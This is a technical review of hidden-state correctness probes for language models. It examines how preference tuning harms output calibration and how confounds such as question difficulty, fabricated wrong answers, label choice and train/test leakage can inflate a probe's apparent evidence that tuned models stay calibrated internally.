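# Confounds and Generalization Failures of Hidden-State Correctness Probes

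## The claim that tuned models stay calibrated inside, and how a probe tests it

A correctness probe is a small classifier trained to predict whether a language model's answer is right from the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. The model stays fixed during this training. Some researchers build probes to catch errors, and others use them to study how training changes a model. Developers tune models on human preferences to help turn them into assistants, but afterward the confidence a model outputs often no longer matches how often it is right. Probes on the same tuned models still predict correctness well, sometimes with far smaller calibration errors than the model's own confidence. Several researchers conclude that calibrated uncertainty remains inside the tuned model but fails to reach the output.

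Tuned models may stay calibrated inside, but a good probe score doesn't establish that they do. A probe can predict errors by detecting that a question is hard for everybody, and its calibrated probabilities may come from the right-or-wrong labels researchers trained it on. Separating these explanations takes several checks.

### How tuning changes output confidence

A base model has learned from a large body of text to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers usually fine-tune it first on example conversations, which is supervised fine-tuning, and then on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to produce high-reward responses, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Direct preference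 optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) sets out, fits the language model straight to the comparisons. For a prompt x with preferred response y₊ and rejected response y₋, DPO minimises

−log σ( β · [ log π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x) − log π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ a frozen copy of its starting point, β a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. "Tuned model" here means the product of any of these stages.

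A predictor is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that answers it assigns a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Pretraining encourages calibration because, if a text continues a certain way in 70% of cases, assigning that continuation a probability of 70% gives the lowest loss. Preference objectives have no such optimum. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the DPO loss always falls as the gap between the two responses widens. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) calls the result preference collapse, where the tuned model may put nearly all its probability on a response that only 70% of people prefer. The paper argues that the same thing happens with multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates probability on one letter whether or not it is correct.

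*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured how tuning changes calibration in six open-weight models with public base and tuned versions (two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3). The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test over 57 subjects, and confidence was the probability the model gave each answer letter. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average. It also raised expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1 points, from about 0.06 to 0.19. The chat template, the markup that arranges text into user and assistant turns, added another 2.7 points of ECE. The effect of tuning varied widely between models. Without the template, ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.080 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.384 in Gemma 3 4B. The experiment did not separate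 the stages of tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the harm comes from the preference stage.

That requires checkpoints from each training stage. Huang and colleagues used Tülu 3, an openly documented series built on Llama 3.1 8B, and counted wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95 on 22,267 factual questions. The base model gave 63 such answers. The count rose to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO, and 852 after a last round of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Confident right answers also rose, from 6.5% to 24.6% of all questions, so part of the rise in confident wrong answers just reflects the model giving high-confidence answers more often. But the share of confident answers that were wrong also grew, from roughly 4% to 13%.

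Supervised fine-tuning had already quadrupled the confident errors. This seems to conflict with Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), who argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that supervised tuning should preserve calibration because it has the same frequency-matching loss as pretraining. When they tuned Qwen3-4B on identical data, supervised tuning cut ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, while GRPO (a reinforcement learning method) cut it only to 0.135 and DPO to 0.117. Their training data covered the seven benchmarks they tested on, which probably helped. That can't be the whole explanation, because *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports the same advantage of supervised tuning over GRPO on data unlike the training set. Although GRPO and DPO lowered ECE here, the starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, and Xie and colleagues attribute the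 small drop to higher accuracy.

Tuning doesn't always harm calibration either. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) compared eight pairs of base and tuned models at sorting voice-assistant requests into 60 categories, and the tuned model was worse calibrated in only five. ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.066 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.396 to 0.329 for Llama 3.1 8B, although the same Llama pair got worse on MMLU in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment. The evidence is thin (500 requests, models under 9 billion parameters, and a rough confidence measure that depends on the length of the label). Still, the base Llama model was already poorly calibrated on this task, and whether tuning harms calibration seems to depend on the task and on how confidence is measured.

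The confidence that models state in words is also less well calibrated in tuned models than in base models. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 models rate their own answers from 0 to 10 on eight classification tasks. The ratings had an average ECE of 0.287 in tuned models and 0.191 in base models.

Xiao and colleagues found ECEs between 0.14 and 0.20 in four preference-tuned models, then applied temperature scaling, which divides the model's output scores by a single constant chosen on held-out questions. Temperature scaling changes no answers and adds no knowledge about any particular question, yet it lowered the ECE from 0.142 to 0.060 for Vicuna-7B and from 0.201 to 0.080 for Mistral-7B. A good part of the miscalibration in these models therefore came from the scale of the output scores, so anyone who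 claims that hidden states retain information that the output lost should compare them with a rescaled output.

### What a probe computes

At every layer and every token position, a language model holds a vector of numbers, usually several thousand of them. This vector is the hidden state, h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products up and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

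The sigmoid then turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes 0.88. To find w and b, researchers have the model answer thousands of questions, mark each answer right or wrong, store the hidden states, and choose the values that give the marked outcomes the highest probability.

A difference-of-means probe needs no such fitting. It averages the hidden states of the right answers, averages those of the wrong answers, and subtracts the second average from the first to get w. For a new state h, the product w·h measures how far h lies towards the "right" side. This score ranks answers, but it isn't a probability until someone fits a scale to it.

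Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a recent example of the fitted kind in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, which studies models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token before the answer, using 10,000 questions from TriviaQA. On four factual benchmarks and two models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, the probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the model's stated confidence.

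### Ranking and calibration are different achievements

Researchers grade probes mainly by three numbers. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer gets a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. To compute ECE, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps weighted by bin size:

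ECE = Σ (n_bin / N) · |accuracy_bin − confidence_bin|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score.

Take ten invented answers, six of them right, and three predictors that score them. The bins are 0.1 wide.

| Answer | Outcome | Sharp | Flat | Sharp, rescaled |
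|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 2 | right | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 3 | right | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 4 | right | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 6 | right | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| 8 | right | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| AUROC | | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
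| ECE | | 0.345 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Brier score | | 0.342 | 0.240 | 0.132 |

Six right and four wrong answers make 24 right-wrong pairs. Under the sharp predictor, answers 1 to 4 each score above all four wrong ones (16 pairs), answer 6 scores above three and answer 8 above two, so AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. But all ten scores fall in the top bin, where mean confidence is 0.945 and accuracy is 0.6, which gives an ECE of 0.345. The flat predictor gives every answer 0.60. It is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the answers are right, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score is still better than the sharp predictor's. Xi and colleagues cite a comparison of 80 real models in which calibration and the ability to separate right from wrong were nearly uncorrelated.

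The last column matters most for the argument about probes. It keeps the sharp predictor's ordering but changes its probabilities, leaving answers 1 to 4 as they were and lowering the other six to around a third. ECE falls from 0.345 to 0.014. Choosing the new probabilities required knowing how often answers in each range are right, but nothing new about any individual answer. Unlike a model's stated confidence, a fitted probe is adjusted with this same information, because training on right-or-wrong labels sets the scale of its probabilities as well as the direction it reads.

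*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares probes with signals taken from the model's output, before and after Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter sigmoid from each signal to correctness on labelled answers. On raw scores, a probe had the best ECE of all the signals compared. Scaling largely removed this advantage, and the output signals then generally had lower ECE than the probes, which scored 0.072 (linear) and 0.039 (small neural network). The linear probe kept the best Brier score, at 0.184 against 0.187 for the best output signal, which suggests that the hidden states held some useful information about correctness.

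But label fitting doesn't explain all of Xi and colleagues' results. Qwen3-14B was right 73% of the time on TriviaQA, where the probe learned its scale, but only 27% of the time on EntityQuestions, a set of questions about named people, places and things. A probe that had learned only the 73% average would have been off by 46 points on EntityQuestions. The actual probe had an ECE of 0.014 there and an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.812 for stated confidence. It must have used some information that differs between the two sets of questions, though it isn't yet known what that information is.

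### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim that tuned models stay calibrated inside has two forms, which are easily confused. The weak form is that a tuned model's hidden states can be used to predict whether its answers are right. The strong form is that the model itself represents well-calibrated uncertainty, that tuning left this representation intact, and that the only failure is in how the representation is turned into output. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) suggest the strong form, that tuned models' overconfidence "reflects a readout failure rather than loss of the underlying signal".

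Huang and colleagues provide some independent reason to take the strong form seriously. They applied the logit lens, which passes the hidden states of intermediate layers through the model's final output step to see which token ranks highest at each layer. In Mistral-7B, the top token's lead over the runner-up stayed near zero through the first 85% of the layers, then rose sharply in the last few. If overconfidence arises that late, earlier layers could well hold better-calibrated confidence. However, confident right answers and confident wrong answers followed nearly the same path up to that point, which weakens the case. The logit lens found no early sign of error in the middle layers, although a trained probe might detect one that the lens misses.

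The weak form is enough for someone who only wants to flag likely errors on familiar data. Getting from there to the strong form takes a chain of further inferences:

1. The probe's test score reflects correctness. Faulty labels, or test questions that closely resemble the training questions, can produce a high score too.
2. The signal concerns the answer and not only the question. As *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) notes, a probe that compares answers across questions can succeed by recognising hard questions. When Xi and colleagues compared only answers to the same question, AUROC fell to 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B.
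3. The signal is specific to this model, for instance to whether it has stored the fact in question. If another model's hidden states predict the same errors equally well, general difficulty is the likelier source.
4. The hidden states contain something that the visible output lacks, even after rescaling.
5. The probe tracks correctness itself. Right answers tend also to be the ones that a model recalls easily, and the ones it endorses when someone asks it separately whether they are correct (its self-judgement). On ordinary data, a probe for either of these would pass as a correctness probe.
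6. The reading survives a change of wording that leaves the facts alone.
7. It carries over to other tasks and subjects. The test here is a frozen probe, one that researchers apply to new data without retraining.
8. The calibration belongs to the model and not to the probe's fitting. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, for example, report lower ECE from probes than from a forecasting model's stated confidence, which fits either reading.
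9. Tuning left the signal intact. A probe on the tuned model alone can't show this, because the base model may have had a better signal, or a different one.
10. The model represents this quantity as its uncertainty, or at least uses it. A probe will find anything that one can decode from a hidden state, including information on which no later step of the model's computation depends.

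## Choosing the answers, labels and splits a probe learns from

A probe learns whatever separates the right answers from the wrong ones in its training data. If the wrong answers are also improbable, oddly phrased or drawn from a few familiar questions, the probe can use those features to score well without learning to detect correctness. Researchers mostly determine whether this can happen before they fit the probe, when they decide where the wrong answers come from, what the label records, which hidden state to read and how to split the data.

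### Where the wrong answers come from

The easiest way to get wrong answers is to fabricate them by replacing the right answer in the dataset with, for example, another city or name. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, warn that a model usually gives such answers a low probability, so the probe may learn likelihood (how probable the answer is under the model) instead of correctness. Probes trained on plain true and false statements have a similar problem, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its own truth probes may track likelihood or coherence.

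The model's own wrong answers avoid this, since the model found them probable enough to produce. But Gekhman and colleagues see a different risk here, which depends on whether the model knows the fact in question:

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the fact | the usual case | a slip |
| Model doesn't know it | a lucky guess | the usual case |

In most ordinary answers, the model either knows the fact and answers correctly, or doesn't know it and answers incorrectly. A probe can tell these two cases apart by detecting whether the model knows the fact, without evaluating the answer it gave. Such a probe would do badly at choosing between two answers to the same question.

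Their remedy is "knowledge-aware" training, which uses only questions whose answers the model seems to know. They had the model answer greedily, always taking the most probable next token, and kept the questions where this answer matched the answer key. For each of these, they sampled 200 more answers at a high temperature, which makes improbable tokens more common, and picked one wrong answer at random. This gave them 2,000 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, each with one right and one wrong answer from the model.

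To test the probe, they sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 other questions, and added the dataset's answer if the model had never produced it. For each question they computed

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

A probe can't raise its K by recognising hard questions, because K compares pairs of answers to the same question. The probe beat every output signal for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average K was 40% higher than that of the best output signal, the model's self-judgement. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B and 14% for Llama-3-8B.

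One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The probe ranked both right answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones, so K was perfect. But it gave them probabilities of only 0.47 and 0.08, which, taken literally, mean that each was more likely wrong than right.

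The knowledge-aware set doesn't completely remove likelihood as a confound. Its right answers are the model's top choices and its wrong ones come from high-temperature sampling, so the right answer in a pair will usually be the more probable one. A probe could therefore still do well in training by tracking likelihood. The test results make it unlikely that this probe tracked only likelihood. In 7.2% of the test questions, the model produced no right answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the dataset's answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one. It is less clear whether knowledge-aware training was necessary, because Gekhman and colleagues didn't train a comparison probe on fabricated or ordinary answers.

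A knowledge-aware set is also the wrong population for testing the claim that tuned models stay calibrated inside. Calibrated uncertainty has to cover the questions a model can't answer, and this set deliberately leaves them out. It also fixes the share of right answers at one half, which shifts the predicted probabilities. A test of that claim needs the model's ordinary answers in their natural proportions. Researchers can then use a within-question measure like K to check that the probe isn't only detecting whether the model knows the fact.

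Mixing answers from different sources can reintroduce likelihood as a confound. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs a correct answer to each question with one of the model's own wrong answers, or with another answer option if the model never gave a wrong one. So on questions the model always gets right, the wrong answer is one the model never produced.

The source of the errors matters in the test set too. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, sort benchmarks for detecting false model output by whether the errors arose naturally, were provoked, or were constructed, and argue that scores are comparable only between sufficiently similar benchmarks. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe distinguished clean from corrupted reasoning with an AUROC of 0.995 for Qwen2.5-3B. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, reports AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.79 on natural errors that three larger models made when answering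 questions about company filings. The tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap to the source of the errors, but a near-perfect score on constructed errors is weak evidence that a probe will detect natural ones.

### What the label records

The simplest label marks one answer right or wrong, and its quality depends on the grader. In Gekhman and colleagues' data, exact matching against the answer key marked only 19% to 40% of the right answers as right, depending on the kind of question, because the same name can be written in several ways. A probe trained on those labels would partly learn whether the model's wording matches the key. Other grading errors can matter less. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) found that their grader marked "true" wrong where the key had "yes", but correcting such labels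 raised AUROC by at most 0.004.

Even a perfect grader produces labels that describe the world, not the model. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A map shows that the sentence is false, but it doesn't show whether the model holds it to be true, false or neither. This does no harm if the goal is to catch errors, but it matters a lot if someone reads the probe's output as the model's degree of belief.

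A label based on one sampled answer is also noisy. If a model gets a question right six times in ten, whether that one answer is right is partly luck. Sampling many answers and using the fraction that are right as the label reduces this noise. In theory, a probe that reads a hidden state from before the answer should learn the same thing from either label, because with both the usual training loss is lowest when the probe outputs the true chance of success given that state.

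The choice of label may change the findings. Subhnil and colleagues had Qwen3 models solve hard mathematics problems, then restarted each failed attempt from many intermediate points, usually 8 or 16 times per point, to measure how often the model could still succeed. In some failures, which they call near misses, recovery stayed possible throughout, while in others a single step made the attempt unrecoverable. For the 8B model, a probe trained on final right-or-wrong labels scored an unrecoverable attempt above a near miss 76% of the time. A probe that used the same hidden states but was trained on recovery rates for the failed attempts did so 40% of the time. The labels may not be the whole cause, because the two probes also differed in training schedule, in how much weight each step got in training, and in whether the score for a step could use information from later steps.

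Semantic entropy needs no answer key. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, sampled ten answers to each question and had another language model group them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Ten answers that all mean Paris give an entropy of 0, while ten split five, three and two among three cities give 1.03. Kossen and colleagues divided questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups and trained linear probes to predict each question's group.

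Kossen and colleagues then compared the entropy-trained probes with accuracy-trained ones at detecting wrong answers, using four question sets and models from Phi-3 Mini to Llama-3-70B. On the dataset used for training, the two kinds performed about equally, with the entropy-trained probes' average AUROC ranging from 2.0 points lower to 2.8 points higher, depending on the model. On other datasets, the entropy-trained probes did better for every model, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. Kossen and colleagues suggest that accuracy-trained probes may learn features specific to one dataset, such as which subjects the model is bad at. Entropy-trained probes could also learn a shortcut by recognizing yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because their answers have few distinct meanings.

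There is some evidence that the entropy-trained probe follows the model's behaviour. When Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted uncertainty also fell, although its training data included no questions with passages.

But a model can be consistently wrong. Wang sampled eight more answers to each question in FinQA, a set of numerical questions about company filings. When all eight agreed with the original answer, that answer was still wrong 15% to 23% of the time, depending on the model. An entropy label would mark these wrong answers as certain. I think the retained-calibration claim has a more basic problem, which is that semantic entropy is computed from the model's sampled output. If tuning has made a model give the same wrong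 answer every time, the label is overconfident too, and even a probe that predicts it perfectly hasn't recovered any information that the output lost.

### Which hidden state to read

At the last token before the answer, a probe can use information about the question and whatever the model has already computed towards its answer. From the end of the answer onwards, it can also use which answer the model gave. Kossen and colleagues found that their probes trained to predict accuracy did about equally well at both positions, and that semantic entropy was only slightly harder to predict before the answer.

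Wang found a larger difference with models that write out their reasoning. Averaging the hidden states over all generated tokens gave an AUROC 0.06 to 0.10 higher than reading the last prompt token, for every model and dataset. But among the FinQA answers on which all eight resamples agreed, the gain was only 0.003 to 0.04. So most of what the probe could detect about confident errors was present before the model had written anything, and may well have been information about the question.

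Later positions also give the probe access to surface features of the text, such as its length, its format and phrases like "the filing does not provide this figure". To test how well a probe could do with such features alone, Wang trained one on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, and it reached an AUROC of 0.625. That is a better baseline for these experiments than 0.5, though the split may have raised the score, because different questions about the same document could appear in both the training and test sets.

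A long reasoning trace contains even more clues to whether the answer is correct. Subhnil and colleagues trained a classifier on eleven features of the written trace, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, and where the final answer appears. Its AUROC was 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model, compared with 0.81 for the hidden-state probe on both. A probe that reads the whole trace can therefore achieve most of its performance by detecting visible signs of difficulty.

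Markup around the text can also affect a probe's scores. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* applied truth probes trained on raw text to statements inside a chat template. The probes still ranked true statements above false ones, with AUROCs of 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen3 8B, but the template shifted their scores by an offset. Such a shift does not change AUROC, but it ruins calibration. Small processing errors can also hurt a probe's performance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports a probe on Mistral-7B that scored 0.534, close to chance, while a processing error was duplicating the token that marks the start of the text.

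### Keeping related answers on the same side

Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each. It gets 50 of them right nine times out of ten, and the other 50 right once in ten. A researcher puts eight answers to each question in the training set and two in the test set, at random. Now take a "probe" that only memorises which questions had mostly right answers in training. On average, the 200 test answers look like this:

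| Questions | Right test answers | Wrong test answers | Memorised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 usually answered right | 90 | 10 | high |
| 50 usually answered wrong | 10 | 90 | low |

There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 right–wrong pairs. The memorised score orders 90 × 90 = 8,100 of them correctly and ties on 1,800, so AUROC is (8,100 + 900)/10,000 = 0.90. This probe has no information about any individual answer. If the researcher instead keeps all ten answers to a question on the same side of the split, the probe has never met the test questions and its AUROC drops to 0.5. Real probes can do something similar, since the hidden states of two answers to one question have a lot in common. (A grouped split doesn't stop a probe from recognising hard questions in general, only from remembering particular ones.)

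Leakage can also push scores down. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* used pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split separated a pair between the training and test sets, the probe tended to give the test example its partner's label, and accuracy at one layer was 0.244, well below chance. Keeping each pair together in one set gave 0.56. Choosing a layer by the leaky scores would have been no better than choosing at random, and possibly worse.

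The direction of the effect depends on how the examples are built. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a probe for which of two replies people prefer, trained on the difference between the replies' hidden states. Each pair appeared twice, the second time with the sign and the label both reversed, so a linear probe that fitted one copy automatically fitted the other. Accuracy was 84.5% with a random split and 56.5% with a split by pair. Correcting a separate error in how the text was cut raised the second figure to 60.6%.

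Keeping each question on one side of the split may not be enough if several questions concern the same person. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested a hidden-state probe on ScientistQA, which has several questions per scientist. For Llama, AUROC was 0.81 with a random split and 0.63 when no scientist appeared on both sides. The two tests also differed in procedure (a single held-out set against cross-validation), but a detector based on deleting keywords from the question fell only from 0.82 to 0.79 between them. Most of the probe's drop therefore probably comes from the shared scientists. For their marriage questions, Gekhman and colleagues also ensured that if a training question asked for someone's spouse, that person was not the answer to a test question, and vice versa. Otherwise a probe could learn about a marriage from a question about one partner and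 be tested on the same marriage with a question about the other.

Leakage between training and test sets can barely change AUROC and still distort other results. Wang found that letting questions about the same document fall on both sides of the split inflated AUROC by at most 0.03, and in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* grouped and ungrouped splits agreed to within 0.003 for all five models. When Subhnil and colleagues tried a split in which 97.6% of test traces shared a problem with the training set, AUROC for the 4B model only moved from 0.814 to 0.817. But with that split, the probe missed unrecoverable failures 8.5 percentage points more often than near misses, compared with 3.7 points when problems were kept apart, after adjusting for trace length, difficulty and similar variables. The larger difference exceeded the 8-point threshold they had set in advance for a meaningful effect.

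Error bars also need answers to be grouped by question, because ten answers to one question aren't ten independent observations. Treating them as independent usually makes a confidence interval too narrow. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* resamples whole questions to compute its confidence intervals.

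## Checking whether the probe reads the question's difficulty or topic

Suppose a model answers 100 science questions and 100 history questions, and gets 80 of the science questions and 30 of the history questions right. A probe on its hidden states detects only the topic, and outputs 0.8 for every science question and 0.3 for every history question.

| Topic | Right | Wrong | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|---|
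| Science | 80 | 20 | 0.8 |
| History | 30 | 70 | 0.3 |

This probe has an ECE of 0 because 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right, as are 30% of those it scores at 0.3. The 110 right and 90 wrong answers make 9,900 pairs. The probe orders a pair correctly when the right answer is about science and the wrong one is about history (80 × 70 = 5,600 pairs), and incorrectly in the reverse case (30 × 20 = 600 pairs). The remaining 3,700 pairs tie because both answers have the same topic, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (5,600 + 1,850)/9,900, or about 0.75. The Brier score is 0.185, against 0.248 for a predictor that always outputs the overall accuracy of 0.55. But within either topic the AUROC is only 0.5, because the probe gives right and wrong answers the same score.

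This works even if the model represents no uncertainty, as long as its hidden states encode what the question is about. The probe learns the values 0.8 and 0.3 from the labels and stores them in its weights. It would stay calibrated even if the mix of topics changed. On a test set of only history questions, it would output 0.3 every time, and 30% of the answers would be right. Xi and colleagues' probe stayed calibrated on a set of questions where accuracy was 27% instead of 73%. It could have done so partly by detecting kinds of question that the model usually gets wrong, provided that the probe's training data also included some of them.

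### Training a second classifier on the question alone

One way to find out how much of a probe's score comes from the question is to train a classifier that sees nothing else. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer factual questions and marked the answers right or wrong. They trained a small neural network to predict the marks from the hidden state at the position where the answer begins. Then they trained a second network of the same design on the same marks, but gave it the output of sBERT, a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters that turns a question into a vector. sBERT represents what a sentence is about fairly well, but it's too small to store many facts, and it has no access to Llama's hidden states. With A for AUROC, their estimate is

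model-specific part ≈ A(hidden state) − A(question encoding)

These are the results for the 8B model:

| Questions | Hidden state | Question only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, unseen domains | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka | 0.771 | 0.667 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, no yes-or-no or numerical questions | 0.757 | 0.641 | 0.116 |
| Mintaka, same, unseen domains | 0.728 | 0.616 | 0.112 |
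| HotpotQA | 0.806 | 0.701 | 0.104 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.732 | 0.554 | 0.178 |
| Explain | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.153 |
| Explain, unseen domains | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.067 |

(For HotpotQA, the paper also gives a question-only score of 0.684, but that is the figure for a different dataset and looks like a copying slip. For Mintaka it prints a gap of 0.085, which doesn't match its own scores.)

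ParaRel consists of fixed-template questions about facts in 31 domains. The question-only classifier scored within 0.062 of the hidden-state probe on this dataset, and within 0.039 with the 70B model (0.860 against 0.899). Both scores fell sharply when the test questions came from domains absent from training. Most of the probe's performance on ParaRel could therefore be achieved from the question alone, and much of it was specific to the training domains.

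A question can help predict whether the model will be marked correct for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. One ParaRel question asks what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, and the answer key accepts only "physics", so a model that replies "mathematics" is marked wrong even though it's right. If many questions about people's fields have this problem, a classifier can do well by predicting "wrong" whenever that template appears. Question format can also be informative. On Mintaka, Llama got 73% of yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of numerical ones. Removing both types and splitting the rest by domain still left a question-only AUROC of 0.616, so the questions contained other, unidentified clues.

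The subtraction depends on two assumptions. The first is that the contributions of the question and the model add up, which AUROC doesn't guarantee. If the probe in the science and history example had a perfect signal for whether each answer is right, its AUROC would be 1, which is 0.25 above the question-only score of 0.75. If the dataset contained only history questions, the question-only score would be 0.5, and the same signal would produce a gap of 0.5. The gap would double only because the topic no longer helps predict which answers are right.

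On ParaRel, the hidden-state probe's AUROC lead over the question-only classifier rose from 0.062 in familiar domains to 0.128 in unseen ones. Seo and colleagues conclude that the probe makes more use of information about the model when the shortcuts are weaker. But the question-only classifier was only 0.174 below a perfect AUROC in the familiar domains, compared with 0.424 in the unseen ones, so the probe had less room to improve on it. The lead is 35% of the available room in the familiar domains and 30% in the unseen ones. Dividing by the available room is a crude correction, but it removes the apparent increase. It can't account for the results on Explain, where the task is to describe a named person, work or event. The lead there shrank from 0.153 to 0.067 even though the available room grew, so for long answers the probe seems to have lost much of its advantage in new domains.

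The second assumption is that sBERT captures everything one could know from the question. If it misses something, such as the need to combine two obscure facts, the subtraction leaves that part in the model's share. A larger language model would probably capture more from the question, and the gap would then shrink.

The name "question-only" can also mislead. The second classifier isn't given Llama's hidden states, but it is trained on Llama's successes and failures, so it can learn that Llama is bad at history. It makes sense to control for this information when testing the retained-calibration claim, because a hidden-state probe can also learn it from the labels, whether or not Llama represents anything about its own weaknesses.

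### What people find hard and what the model gets wrong

A probe can rely on difficulty only if the hidden states contain information about it. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tested this on about 4,000 competition mathematics problems for secondary-school students, each with a difficulty score estimated from the competitors' results. They trained linear probes on hidden states from before the model wrote anything. One probe predicted the human difficulty score, and another predicted the model's success rate, the share of its sampled answers to a problem that were right. They also trained a classifier to predict each of these using only the words in the problem, weighted by how distinctive they are.

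The table shows Spearman correlations between predicted and actual values. This measure compares two rankings, where 1 means they have the same order and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model | Human difficulty: probe | Human difficulty: words | Success rate: probe | Success rate: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
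| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

So how hard people find a problem is easier to read from the hidden states than how often the model itself will solve it. Human difficulty is the same whichever model answers, which makes it a clear case of question-side information. A probe trained on right-or-wrong labels therefore has a strong difficulty signal within reach, and will use it to the extent that difficulty predicts the labels. The table also provides evidence against the second assumption behind the subtraction method. Words alone predicted human difficulty at 0.72 to 0.74, well below the hidden states, so a weak reader can miss a good deal of question-side information. (sBERT is a better reader than a word counter, and how much it misses is unclear.)

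Lugoloobi and colleagues argue that the success-rate probe measures something other than human difficulty. At every level of reasoning effort, the probe's score predicted better than the human difficulty rating whether the majority of five GPT-OSS answers would be right. The correlation between the probe's predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45 as effort increased. These results are decent evidence that the probe detects more than what students find hard, but they don't show that the signal is specific to GPT-OSS, because some problems may be hard for language models generally and easy for people.

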